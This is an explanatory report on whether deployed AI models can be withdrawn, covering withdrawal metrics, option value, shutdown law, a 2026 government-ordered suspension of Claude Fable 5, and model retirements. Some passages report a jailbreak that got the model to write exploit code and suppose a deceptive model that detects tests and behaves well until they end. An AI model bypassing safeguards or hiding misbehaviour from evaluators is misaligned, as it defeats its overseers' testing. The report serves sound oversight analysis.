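# Measuring Whether Deployed AI Models Can Still Be Withdrawn

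## What it means to withdraw a deployed AI model

An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input (a question, an X-ray image, a page of accounts) into an output. Developers produce the weights through training, which takes months for the largest models. A model is deployed once people outside the developer's laboratory use it for real work. Withdrawing the model means ending that use. The developer, a company that resells access, a government with the legal power, or a customer who decides to stop using the model can do this.

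A deployed model can still be withdrawn only if three conditions hold. Someone must have the power to stop it. Its users must have a fallback, such as another model, older software or human staff. Finally, no copies can be left running elsewhere. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and whether they hold depends largely on how the model reached its users.

### How a model reaches its users, and who can stop it

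Most people use AI models as hosted services. A company called the provider, usually the model's developer, runs the model in a data centre. Users send requests through a website, an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The provider can end all use of the hosted service by refusing requests, while a customer can end only its own use.

Many businesses buy access to a developer's model through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft. The developer and the reseller may both be able to cut off access, depending on their agreement and on which of them holds the weights. A software firm may also build the model into a product, such as a hospital record system that summarises notes. The product's users may not know which model it uses. They can turn the feature off if the firm provides a setting for it. Otherwise, they have to wait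 for the firm or its provider to act.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads one of these open-weight models can stop their own copy, but nobody can stop all the copies at once.

In *Deployment corrections*, a plan for responding to dangerous models after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note that most AI deployments run on large computer clusters owned by cloud companies. Those companies could therefore help enforce a shutdown, even of a model with public weights, provided that investigators can trace which machines run it.

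A 2026 case shows how the routes differ in practice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Although the order did not require a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026), Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance, and kept its other models available. Access began to return after 19 days. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reported on 1 July that the models were back on Anthropic's own services, but not yet for customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry platform.

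### Five acts that "switching it off" runs together

What Anthropic did in June was to cease serving two models. People who talk of switching an AI model off may have that in mind, or any of four other things:

1. Ceasing to serve the model: the provider stops answering requests for it.
2. Returning to an earlier version, which works only if the older model still exists and the users' software still runs with it.
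3. Replacing the model with a rival from another provider.
4. Removing every copy, including those on machines that the developer has never heard of.
5. Doing the work without AI.

A hospital might use an AI model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened and which medicines to continue. The provider might host the model, while a research group in the hospital keeps a copy of the developer's published weights on its own server.

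The provider can stop serving the model within minutes. The hospital cannot go back to the earlier version, because the provider stopped offering it in the spring and the record system has since been changed to suit the new one. A rival's model could draft the discharge letters well enough, but switching would take about twelve weeks of contract work, privacy review and testing on old cases. Nobody can remove every copy of the model, because the hospital can wipe the researchers' server but strangers have the same file. Without AI, the hospital can produce fewer than half the letters it needs. The doctors still know how to write them, but they used to dictate them to medical secretaries, most of whom left two years ago.

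Whether the model can be withdrawn has no single answer here, because deleting its copies and replacing its work are separate problems. If the developer had kept the weights private, it could delete every copy in an afternoon, but the hospital would be just as short of letters. A regulator worried about a dangerous capability will mainly ask whether every copy can be deleted, while the hospital's managers will ask whether there are enough secretaries to write the letters.

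### Measuring how reversible a deployment is

For decades, environmental law has had similar trouble defining irreversible harm. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that reversibility may be "a continuum, not a dichotomy", so the question should be how much it would cost to undo an effect. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may grow back and look much the same but have a different ecology. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, separates effects that fade by themselves from effects that somebody has to reverse. Both kinds occur with AI, since some users stop using an old model unprompted, while others will keep using it until someone finds their copy.

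If reversibility comes in degrees, it needs units. Three quantities cover most of what matters.

The time to withdraw a model runs from the decision to withdraw it to the end of its use. Suppose the hospital's managers decide at 9 a.m. on Monday to stop all use by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The record system stops sending requests within twenty minutes, but a scheduling tool that nobody had put on the list keeps using the model until late Tuesday.

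Residual use is the share of former use that continues after the withdrawal was due to be complete. If staff sent the model 1,000 requests a day before the decision, and 40 a day still go to a researchers' server after the deadline, residual use is 4 per cent. Strictly, the withdrawal is then still incomplete, and with an open-weight model it may never be complete. A sensible report therefore gives both the time it took for use to fall below a stated level, say 5 per cent, and the residual use. Even if use falls below that level quickly, the withdrawal may have achieved little if the remaining use includes the use that prompted it.

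Withdrawal loss is the output or service lost between the withdrawal and recovery by way of the fallback. Let N(t) be normal output at time t, meaning what users would have produced with the model still in place, and A(t) what they actually produce. With withdrawal at t₀ and recovery at t₁, the loss is

$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \big[N(t) - A(t)\big]\,dt$$

On a graph of output over time, the total lost output is the area between the line for normal output and the lower line for actual output. Engineers use the same area to measure how much service a power grid or water system loses after an earthquake.

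Suppose the hospital normally sends 200 letters each working day, but only 80 when the doctors have to work without a model. The rival model takes 60 working days to arrive, and output then rises linearly from 80 back to 200 over another 20 days as staff get used to it. The hospital sends 60 × 120 = 7,200 fewer letters during the wait and ½ × 20 × 120 = 1,200 fewer during the recovery. The total loss is 8,400 letters, or 42 days of normal work. If the hospital had instead tested a rival model last year and could bring it fully into service after five days, the loss would be 5 × 120 = 600 letters. The time to withdraw and the residual use are the same in both cases.

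If output settles at 190 letters a day, the calculated loss grows without limit, so one has to set an end date and report the lasting gap separately. If the doctors later work through the backlog, output exceeds its normal level for a while and the calculated loss shrinks, even though patients had already gone home without a letter. The formula also misses errors in the letters and leaves out any harm the model would have done had it stayed in use.

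In the Fable suspension, all customers lost access to the same models on the same day. A customer that could move its work to another Anthropic model that evening may have lost almost nothing, but any without a fallback lost at least 19 days of output, and more if they bought access through a reseller.

### Why an open choice has value

Keeping a fallback costs money every year, and in most years nobody needs it. The case for paying anyway goes back to two economics papers on forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how planners should decide when they do not yet know how much a development will harm the environment. Their example, as Sunstein retells it, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities may preserve or open to clear-cut logging. Preserving the forest this year leaves them free to allow logging next year, but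 logging it is irreversible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. He concluded that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will take the irreversible step too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The reasoning needs only two periods. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it compactly. Call the second-period benefit B₀ if the forest stands and B₁ if it is gone, both unknown today but known at the start of the second period. The option value is

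$$E\big[\max(B_0, B_1)\big] - \max\big(E[B_0],\, E[B_1]\big)$$

where E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is what planners can expect if they wait, learn, and then take the better course. The second is what they can expect if they settle on one course now, using averages. The difference is never negative, since planners who have learned something can still do what they would have done in ignorance.

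The same calculation applies to the hospital's remaining secretaries. If the hospital dismisses them, it will rely on the model permanently. Next year that will be worth 100,000 euros if the model proves reliable and 20,000 if it does not, with even odds, so 60,000 on average. Keeping the secretaries is worth 50,000 either way, so dismissing them has the higher average value. But if the hospital waits a year to learn whether the model is reliable, it can automate if it is and keep the secretaries if it is not, which is worth 75,000 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth 15,000 euros, and the hospital should wait unless dismissing the secretaries a year earlier would gain it more than that.

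All of this depends on learning something in the meantime. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance will remain afterwards. A hospital that keeps its secretaries but never checks the model's letters is paying for an option it cannot use well. Sunstein adds that irreversible losses can lie on both sides. The hospital cannot recover money spent on a standby system, nor can it undo harm to a patient caused by putting off a better tool. The theory is also better supported for all-or-nothing choices than for gradual ones. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

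The mathematics also does not determine how large option value is. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. It also cites a small survey of 158 people about a lake in Iowa, in which the cost of committing early came to more than 75 per cent of what people would pay for cleaner water. Someone would have to calculate option value for each AI deployment, using the withdrawal loss as one of the inputs.

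### From limits on users to full shutdown

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as the deaths of millions, care about withdrawal because developers may discover a model's dangers only after releasing it, when ending its use may be the only remedy. Some of them also argue that there may be only one chance to get AI right, in which case it would be vital that withdrawal still works when it is needed.

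O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why testing before release will miss some problems. The tests are immature. Some failures arise only when a model interacts with other systems, or with people who mean harm. A deceptive model might detect a test and behave well until it is over. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release, for example by connecting it to software tools.

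Their answer is a range of "deployment corrections", of which withdrawal is the most extreme. A developer can block particular users, or admit only those on an approved list. It can cap the number of requests per hour. It can weaken the model by filtering its outputs or limiting how much text it can take in at once, and it can forbid high-stakes applications. The last option is shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power, destroying the model, or barring its return until independent reviewers approve.

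Two of their hypothetical incidents show how a developer might choose between limiting access to a model and removing it entirely. In one, criminals and political operatives exploit a model after its developer raises the hourly limit on requests. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers get past a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping the approved customers connected but decides that the attackers could break into those accounts too, so it removes all access. Safety-critical customers then fall back on weaker systems or human operators.

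The milder measures assume that a provider knows who its users are. O'Brien and colleagues warned that the users of products built on a model are hard to identify, and events in June 2026 supported their warning. The US government had asked for a restriction on one group of people, but Anthropic shut out everybody because, by McCann's account, it had no reliable way to apply a narrower restriction.

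A developer cannot apply any of these corrections to a model it no longer controls, and it loses control if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. This is the main reason O'Brien and colleagues want developers to keep control of access. They acknowledge that open release benefits outside researchers, and ask developers to look for other ways to provide those benefits. Contracts with partner companies that hold a copy of the weights need to require those companies to carry out the developer's corrections. Customer contracts need to allow for sudden restrictions and require a fallback wherever an interruption could hurt someone.

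A developer that can withdraw a model may still choose not to. A shutdown breaks customers' products, may send them to a less careful competitor, and exposes the developer to legal claims if its contracts did not allow for a shutdown. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because its output was toxic, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it, and they expect companies to hesitate more as customers build models deeper into their work.

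## Legal and technical power to shut a model off

A kill-switch provision is a rule in a law or agreement about stopping an AI system. People use the phrase for a technical means of stopping the system, such as a red button on a machine or a setting that makes a provider's servers refuse requests, for a legal requirement that developers have such a means, and for a government's power to order a developer to use it.

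Legal and technical power to shut a model off can each exist without the other. In June 2026, Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 because the model ran only on the company's servers and those of its cloud partners. No American law on advanced AI required Anthropic to keep that ability, and the government used an export law to make it switch the model off.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

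Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for hiring, lending or policing, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The provider must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. Whoever is using the system controls the button, so a hospital could halt its own diagnostic tool, but the same tool would keep running in every other hospital, and so would any general-purpose model it is built on.

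Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

The Act defines "withdrawal" more narrowly than ending a model's use. Withdrawing a system means keeping one still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company that stopped selling a recruitment tool but let existing customers keep using it would have withdrawn it under the Act. What Anthropic did to Fable 5 was closer to a recall.

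Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. However, the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. It is therefore unclear how far a recall would extend to products that other firms have built on the model. The provider would also be unable to recall copies of an open-weight model that others had downloaded.

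Only the Commission's power applies so far. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 14 and 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The Commission has had its power under Article 93 since 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the US government acted against Fable, so it could not have made any such request at that time.

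### American laws and voluntary promises

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a general shutdown duty for AI developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as halting the training, the model and any derivatives of it, but only where the developer controlled them, so other people's copies of an open-weight model fell outside the duty. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

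The state laws that followed are about disclosure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report incidents to the state. The deadline is 24 hours in California for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York for safety incidents. Neither law requires a developer to be able to shut a model off, and neither lets the state order a shutdown. Developers can choose whether to include a shutdown procedure in their framework, but must follow it if they do.

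Voluntary promises add little. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. They did not specify what would happen to models already in use. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the twenty have not published the safety frameworks they also promised. Six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to shut a model down.

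### Plans for an AI emergency

China has gone further in treating AI incidents as emergencies. Its general emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and in September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, but companies do not have to follow them.

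Zhang and colleagues propose that, in the response phase, developers suspend or restrict access to a critically dangerous model, both for the public and for their own staff. Cloud companies would cut off the hardware if a model were spreading by itself. During recovery, companies and agencies would investigate what went wrong without assigning blame, and run regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a simulated incident.

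The cited precedent for suspending access is mild. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after a fault came to light, but left the rest of the service running. In early 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Nobody could stop every copy, so central regulators, citing data security, restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

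### Three days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 through its own services on 9 June, three days before the order came. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that it also became available that day through AWS, Microsoft Foundry and others. Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

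According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

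The directive arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a copy obtained by Bloomberg. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The letter gave no reason. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for all users.

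Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Commerce Department can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated access through an API as an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department the authority it assumed it already had when it wrote the letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

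Reddie explains that the law fits badly because export controls assume that something crosses a border, but Fable's weights could stay in the United States while foreigners used the model. He adds that Anthropic may also have had a political purpose in shutting off access for everyone. The company had lawful reasons to do so and an interest in showing how much damage the order did, and outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced the decision.

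### Whether the order was justified

The administration cited national security. Bove reports that officials feared hostile actors could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding and predicted that the same standard would halt all new releases by leading developers.

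Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could reproduce the code that exploited a vulnerability, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere almost everything that withdrawing Fable took away. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers with access to the report could repeat the tests.

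The government's better argument is that a different jailbreak might have removed most of Fable's safeguards, giving anyone with an account something close to Mythos 5. The two shared an underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model. Nobody had found such a jailbreak, but Anthropic says that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The two sides were therefore partly arguing about whether a small weakness in the safeguards is evidence of a larger one. Amazon's report does not settle that question, and Lutnick did not try to settle it in his letter.

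Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Its complaint about the process is stronger than its complaint about the outcome, because neither the company nor its customers could tell from the letter what would end the suspension.

Negotiation eventually ended the controls. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, by Bove's count, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests like those in Amazon's report. Customers of the cloud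 resellers got it back "soon after", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, which gives no dates.

### How long the stop took

Anyone with an account could observe the shutdown. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, still had access to Fable in Anthropic's chat app and coding tool at 9.01 p.m. Eastern time, after Anthropic had announced the suspension. He then ran a script that sent the model a one-word greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9.58 p.m., but at 9.59 p.m. the API returned an error with a suggestion to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For this user, the model stopped working 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order.

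Most of that time probably went to reading the letter, deciding what to do and telling customers, since the cut-off itself happened between two requests a minute apart. Willison sent separate short requests, so his log does not show what happened to an answer already in progress. An AI agent's longer jobs consist of many requests in a row, so a job still running at the cut-off would presumably have failed at its next request.

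Anthropic needed AWS, as the reseller, to revoke access to the models on its platform. In a notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. AWS complied that night, but a slow or unwilling reseller would have delayed the withdrawal.

Firms that had put Fable into their own products found out at different speeds and handled it differently:

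- The note-taking company Notion switched its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).
- At GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, everyone who selected Fable in the chat feature got an error until the company removed the model from the menu. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), its incident record, shows that users then had to pick another model by hand.
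- LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests to many models, returned an error to software that asked for Fable by name, and made its automatic routing skip the model (LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* explains the change).
- Netlify, which hosts websites, posted a notice that requests to Fable were failing at 4.25 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, eleven hours after the order. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) has a copy.

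Public incident records are a poor guide to how long the suspension lasted. Netlify marked its incident resolved after two days, more than two weeks before Fable returned. Notion kept its incident open for 18 days and 19 hours.

Residual use of Fable was probably close to zero, since Anthropic and its partners could refuse every request. The errors at GitLab show that people kept trying to use the model after losing access, but those attempts failed. No independent body checked for residual use, and Anthropic's servers hold the only complete record. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to look for indirect routes to the models, such as software that automatically adopts the newest model or a supplier that might keep forwarding requests.

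Nobody has published a withdrawal loss for the suspension, but an invented example gives an idea of its size. If a software team completes 50 tasks a day with Fable and 45 with Opus 4.8, it loses 60 tasks over the 12 weekdays of the suspension, a little more than one day's work. If its tool instead returns errors and nobody switches to Opus until the end of the first day, the team loses all 50 of that day's tasks and 55 over the other eleven days, 105 in total. The team loses almost as many tasks in one day without a working fallback as in eleven days with a slightly worse model, which is why Notion's automatic switch was worth having.

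### Why Fable was an easy case

Fable's users had three days, Tuesday to Thursday, to come to depend on it. They had been working without it on 8 June, and their older tools and habits were still there. Hardly anyone could have dismissed staff, rewritten a contract or rebuilt a product around the model in that time.

Opus 4.8 was also an unusually close fallback. It came from the same provider, so most customers could switch without opening a new account. Even before the suspension, it answered in Fable's place when Fable's safeguards caught a request on a sensitive topic, which Anthropic said at launch would happen in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Still, Greenberg Traurig warned that some companies would have to check their customer commitments, data rules and validation procedures before switching.

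The case would have been harder if the order had also covered Opus 4.8, just as the Pentagon's exclusion earlier in the year covered all Anthropic products for the Defense Department and its partners. It would also have been harder if customers had used the model for three years and the provider had long since retired its predecessor. Anthropic obeyed within hours, but a provider that disputed the order in court, or operated from a country with no interest in enforcing it, might have kept its model running for months.

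### What can be counted

On 7 October 2026, governments could use two of the powers described above: the Commission's under Article 93 and the US Commerce Department's over exports, although the legal basis for applying export controls to AI models is disputed. No provision in force in the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires a developer to keep a technical means of stopping its model. Articles 14 and 20 of the AI Act will change this in Europe from December 2027, but only for high-risk systems.

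Governments have issued one order that led to the suspension of general access to a model, if *Fable's Return and Fallout* is right that the June order was the first. The count would be higher if it included narrower orders, such as China's restrictions on OpenClaw.

Shutdown drills are harder to count because none of these laws requires them, and companies that hold them don't have to tell anyone. The tabletop exercises that Zhang and colleagues recommend would test whether staff know whom to call, but only a real interruption would reveal a forgotten scheduling tool that still sends requests to the model. A provider could rehearse a shutdown at little expense by refusing requests to a single model for an hour, announced in advance, and publishing how many customers' products failed.

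The best figure for the time between a shutdown order and the model stopping is Willison's 4 hours and 38 minutes, measured on one account. No law sets a limit in hours to compare it with. Article 20 requires corrective action "immediately", and SB 1047 would have required the ability to shut a model down "promptly".

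## Dependence on particular model versions and what happens when they are retired

Orders like the one against Fable are rare, but providers withdraw older models every few weeks to make room for new ones. They announce a date in advance (deprecation), and on that date they stop serving the model (retirement). These planned withdrawals provide the fullest record of what happens to software and people when a model they rely on is withdrawn.

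### What a model's name stands for

When a doctor at the hospital in the earlier example clicks "draft letter", the record system sends the provider a request. The request contains a key that identifies the hospital's account, the name of a model, a few settings, the patient's notes and a prompt (standing instructions such as "list each medicine with its dose"). The provider's servers run the model that the name currently refers to and send back the output. The record system then splits the output into parts and puts each in the right box on a form. The system's programmers wrote that last step based on what one particular model tended to produce.

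A customer can specify a model in two ways. A pinned name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one fixed version, while an alias, such as gemini-flash-latest, refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. According to Google's release notes, gemini-flash-latest moved to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Software that used the alias needed no new model name either time, so a customer could go through both changes without deciding whether the new model was fit for the job.

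Pinning avoids this only as long as the provider keeps serving the same model under that name. Google advises most developers to name a specific stable model, because stable models "usually don't change", and gives gemini-3.5-flash as its example. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending every request for gemini-3.5-flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Developers also get confused about which model names will keep working. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would still work after OpenAI shut down the dated version behind it, and whether switching to the alias was a safe way to migrate. Switching was not safe, because OpenAI's list of deprecations gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for both names.

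### Errors and silent replacements

Requests for a retired Anthropic model fail. Before Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, the automation company Make warned customers, who use it to link apps into workflows, that any workflow still using either model would stop working. The warning appeared in Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*.

Google increasingly forwards requests for retired models to another model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, at an introductory price that was to last until the end of December. Eight weeks later it deprecated the model and routed all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

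Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, lets customers with standard deployments choose to upgrade as soon as there is a new default version, upgrade only when the current version retires, or never upgrade. If they choose never to upgrade, their software gets the error "410 Gone" from the retirement date onwards. Customers with reserved capacity must migrate by hand.

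An error does more damage on the first day, but somebody notices it. With forwarding, the letters keep coming and the hospital may not learn that a different model is writing them. A casual user is probably better off with forwarding, but a hospital that has tested one version for safety has more reason to prefer the error, provided it has a fallback ready.

Forwarding doesn't always prevent errors either. Google announced on 2 November 2026 that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such notices. The notice also listed breaking changes, including a new name for the setting that controls how long the model reasons. Software that still sends the old settings may therefore fail even though Google forwards its requests.

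### How a better model breaks an application

Some updates break customers' code because they remove settings or rename tools that the code uses. Programmers have long used a setting called temperature to control how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes temperature. In September, Google updated Antigravity, an agent that edits files and runs programs, and renamed most of its tools. For example, write_file became write_to_file, with different parameters. Customers who ran the tools on their own machines had 18 days to rewrite their code before the old version shut down.

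Other changes produce no error message. Private DevOps (2026), a vendor's blog, lists changes in refusals, response times, and the format of data and tool calls among those that can happen this way. It warns that a company may learn of them only weeks later, from a customer's complaint. At the hospital, a new model might open every letter with a friendly sentence, which the record system pastes into the box for the diagnosis. It might decline to state a morphine dose. If the prompt contains the line "NEVER leave out allergies", added because the old model kept omitting them, a new model that follows instructions more closely might mention allergies in every paragraph.

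A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. A positive flip goes the other way. Suppose the hospital tests both models on 1,000 old cases, counting a letter as right if a doctor finds no error in it:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 20 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 93 per cent, yet 50 letters that used to be right are now wrong. If a is the old accuracy, b the new accuracy, p the share of positive flips and n the share of negative flips, then

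$$b - a = p - n, \qquad \max(0,\, a-b) \;\le\; n \;\le\; \min(a,\, 1-b)$$

If the old model is 90 per cent accurate and the new one is 93 per cent accurate, the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong can be anything from 0 to 7 per cent. If the provider publishes only the two accuracies, the hospital cannot tell whether the change will break 0 or 70 letters in every thousand. The hospital has to compare the two models on each of its own cases.

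At 200 letters a day, the new model makes 14 errors where the old one made 20. Whether patients are better off depends on whether doctors catch the errors. Suppose nearly all the old model's errors were in letters for kidney patients, and the doctors had learned to check those letters and caught all 20 errors. The new model still makes 4 of the old errors, which the doctors also catch, but its other 10 are in letters that nobody has checked for a year. The number of errors that reach a family doctor rises from none to 10 a day, even though the new model makes fewer errors overall.

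Some flips would happen even without a change of model, because language models can answer the same request differently on different runs. The hospital should therefore also run the old model twice and compare the results. If 15 letters go from right to wrong between those two runs, roughly 15 of the 50 negative flips may be due to chance. The hospital can do this only while the provider still serves the old model. After that, it has to rely on whatever outputs it saved.

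It can be hard to verify that an app depends on a particular model version. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a complaint on Google's forum, a developer reports that an old preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only model that did one simple task in an app reliably, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90 per cent of the time. The developer cites thousands of logs but does not include them. The prompt may also have suited the old model so closely that rewriting it would have fixed much of the problem. Google shut the old model down on 31 March 2026, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison through its API.

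### The retirements of late 2026

The providers differ widely in how long they give customers to do such tests.

| Model | Served by | Announced | Service ends | Notice | Later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | OpenAI | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | Fail |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | Fail |
| GPT-4o, last version | Microsoft | By individual notice | 1 October 2026 | At least 60 days | Go to a replacement or fail, depending on the customer's setup |
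| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, according to Releasebot | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Same day | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

If testing and approval take the hospital ten weeks, three months is enough. Anthropic's 61 days would be nine days too short. With Google's 29 days, an untested model would write the letters for about six weeks.

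OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. It gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months, but its notices since December 2025 have all been between 60 and 62 days. Microsoft sets most retirement dates at launch, 18 months ahead, so customers who check these dates have the longest warning.

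Providers also change published retirement dates. Developers using Gemini 2.5 Pro at first planned for its retirement on 17 June 2026, and one complained in *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro* that the newer models on offer were still previews. By June, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October as the earliest possible date. On 18 September Google wrote that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would run until further notice, which it gave 45 days later. OpenAI has also postponed retirements. An email reproduced in *Deprecation notice* gave 23 July 2026 as the end date for one version of a speech model, but OpenAI's list now gives 6 January 2027. Customers who migrate by the original date do the work earlier than necessary, and I suspect some will take the next date less seriously.

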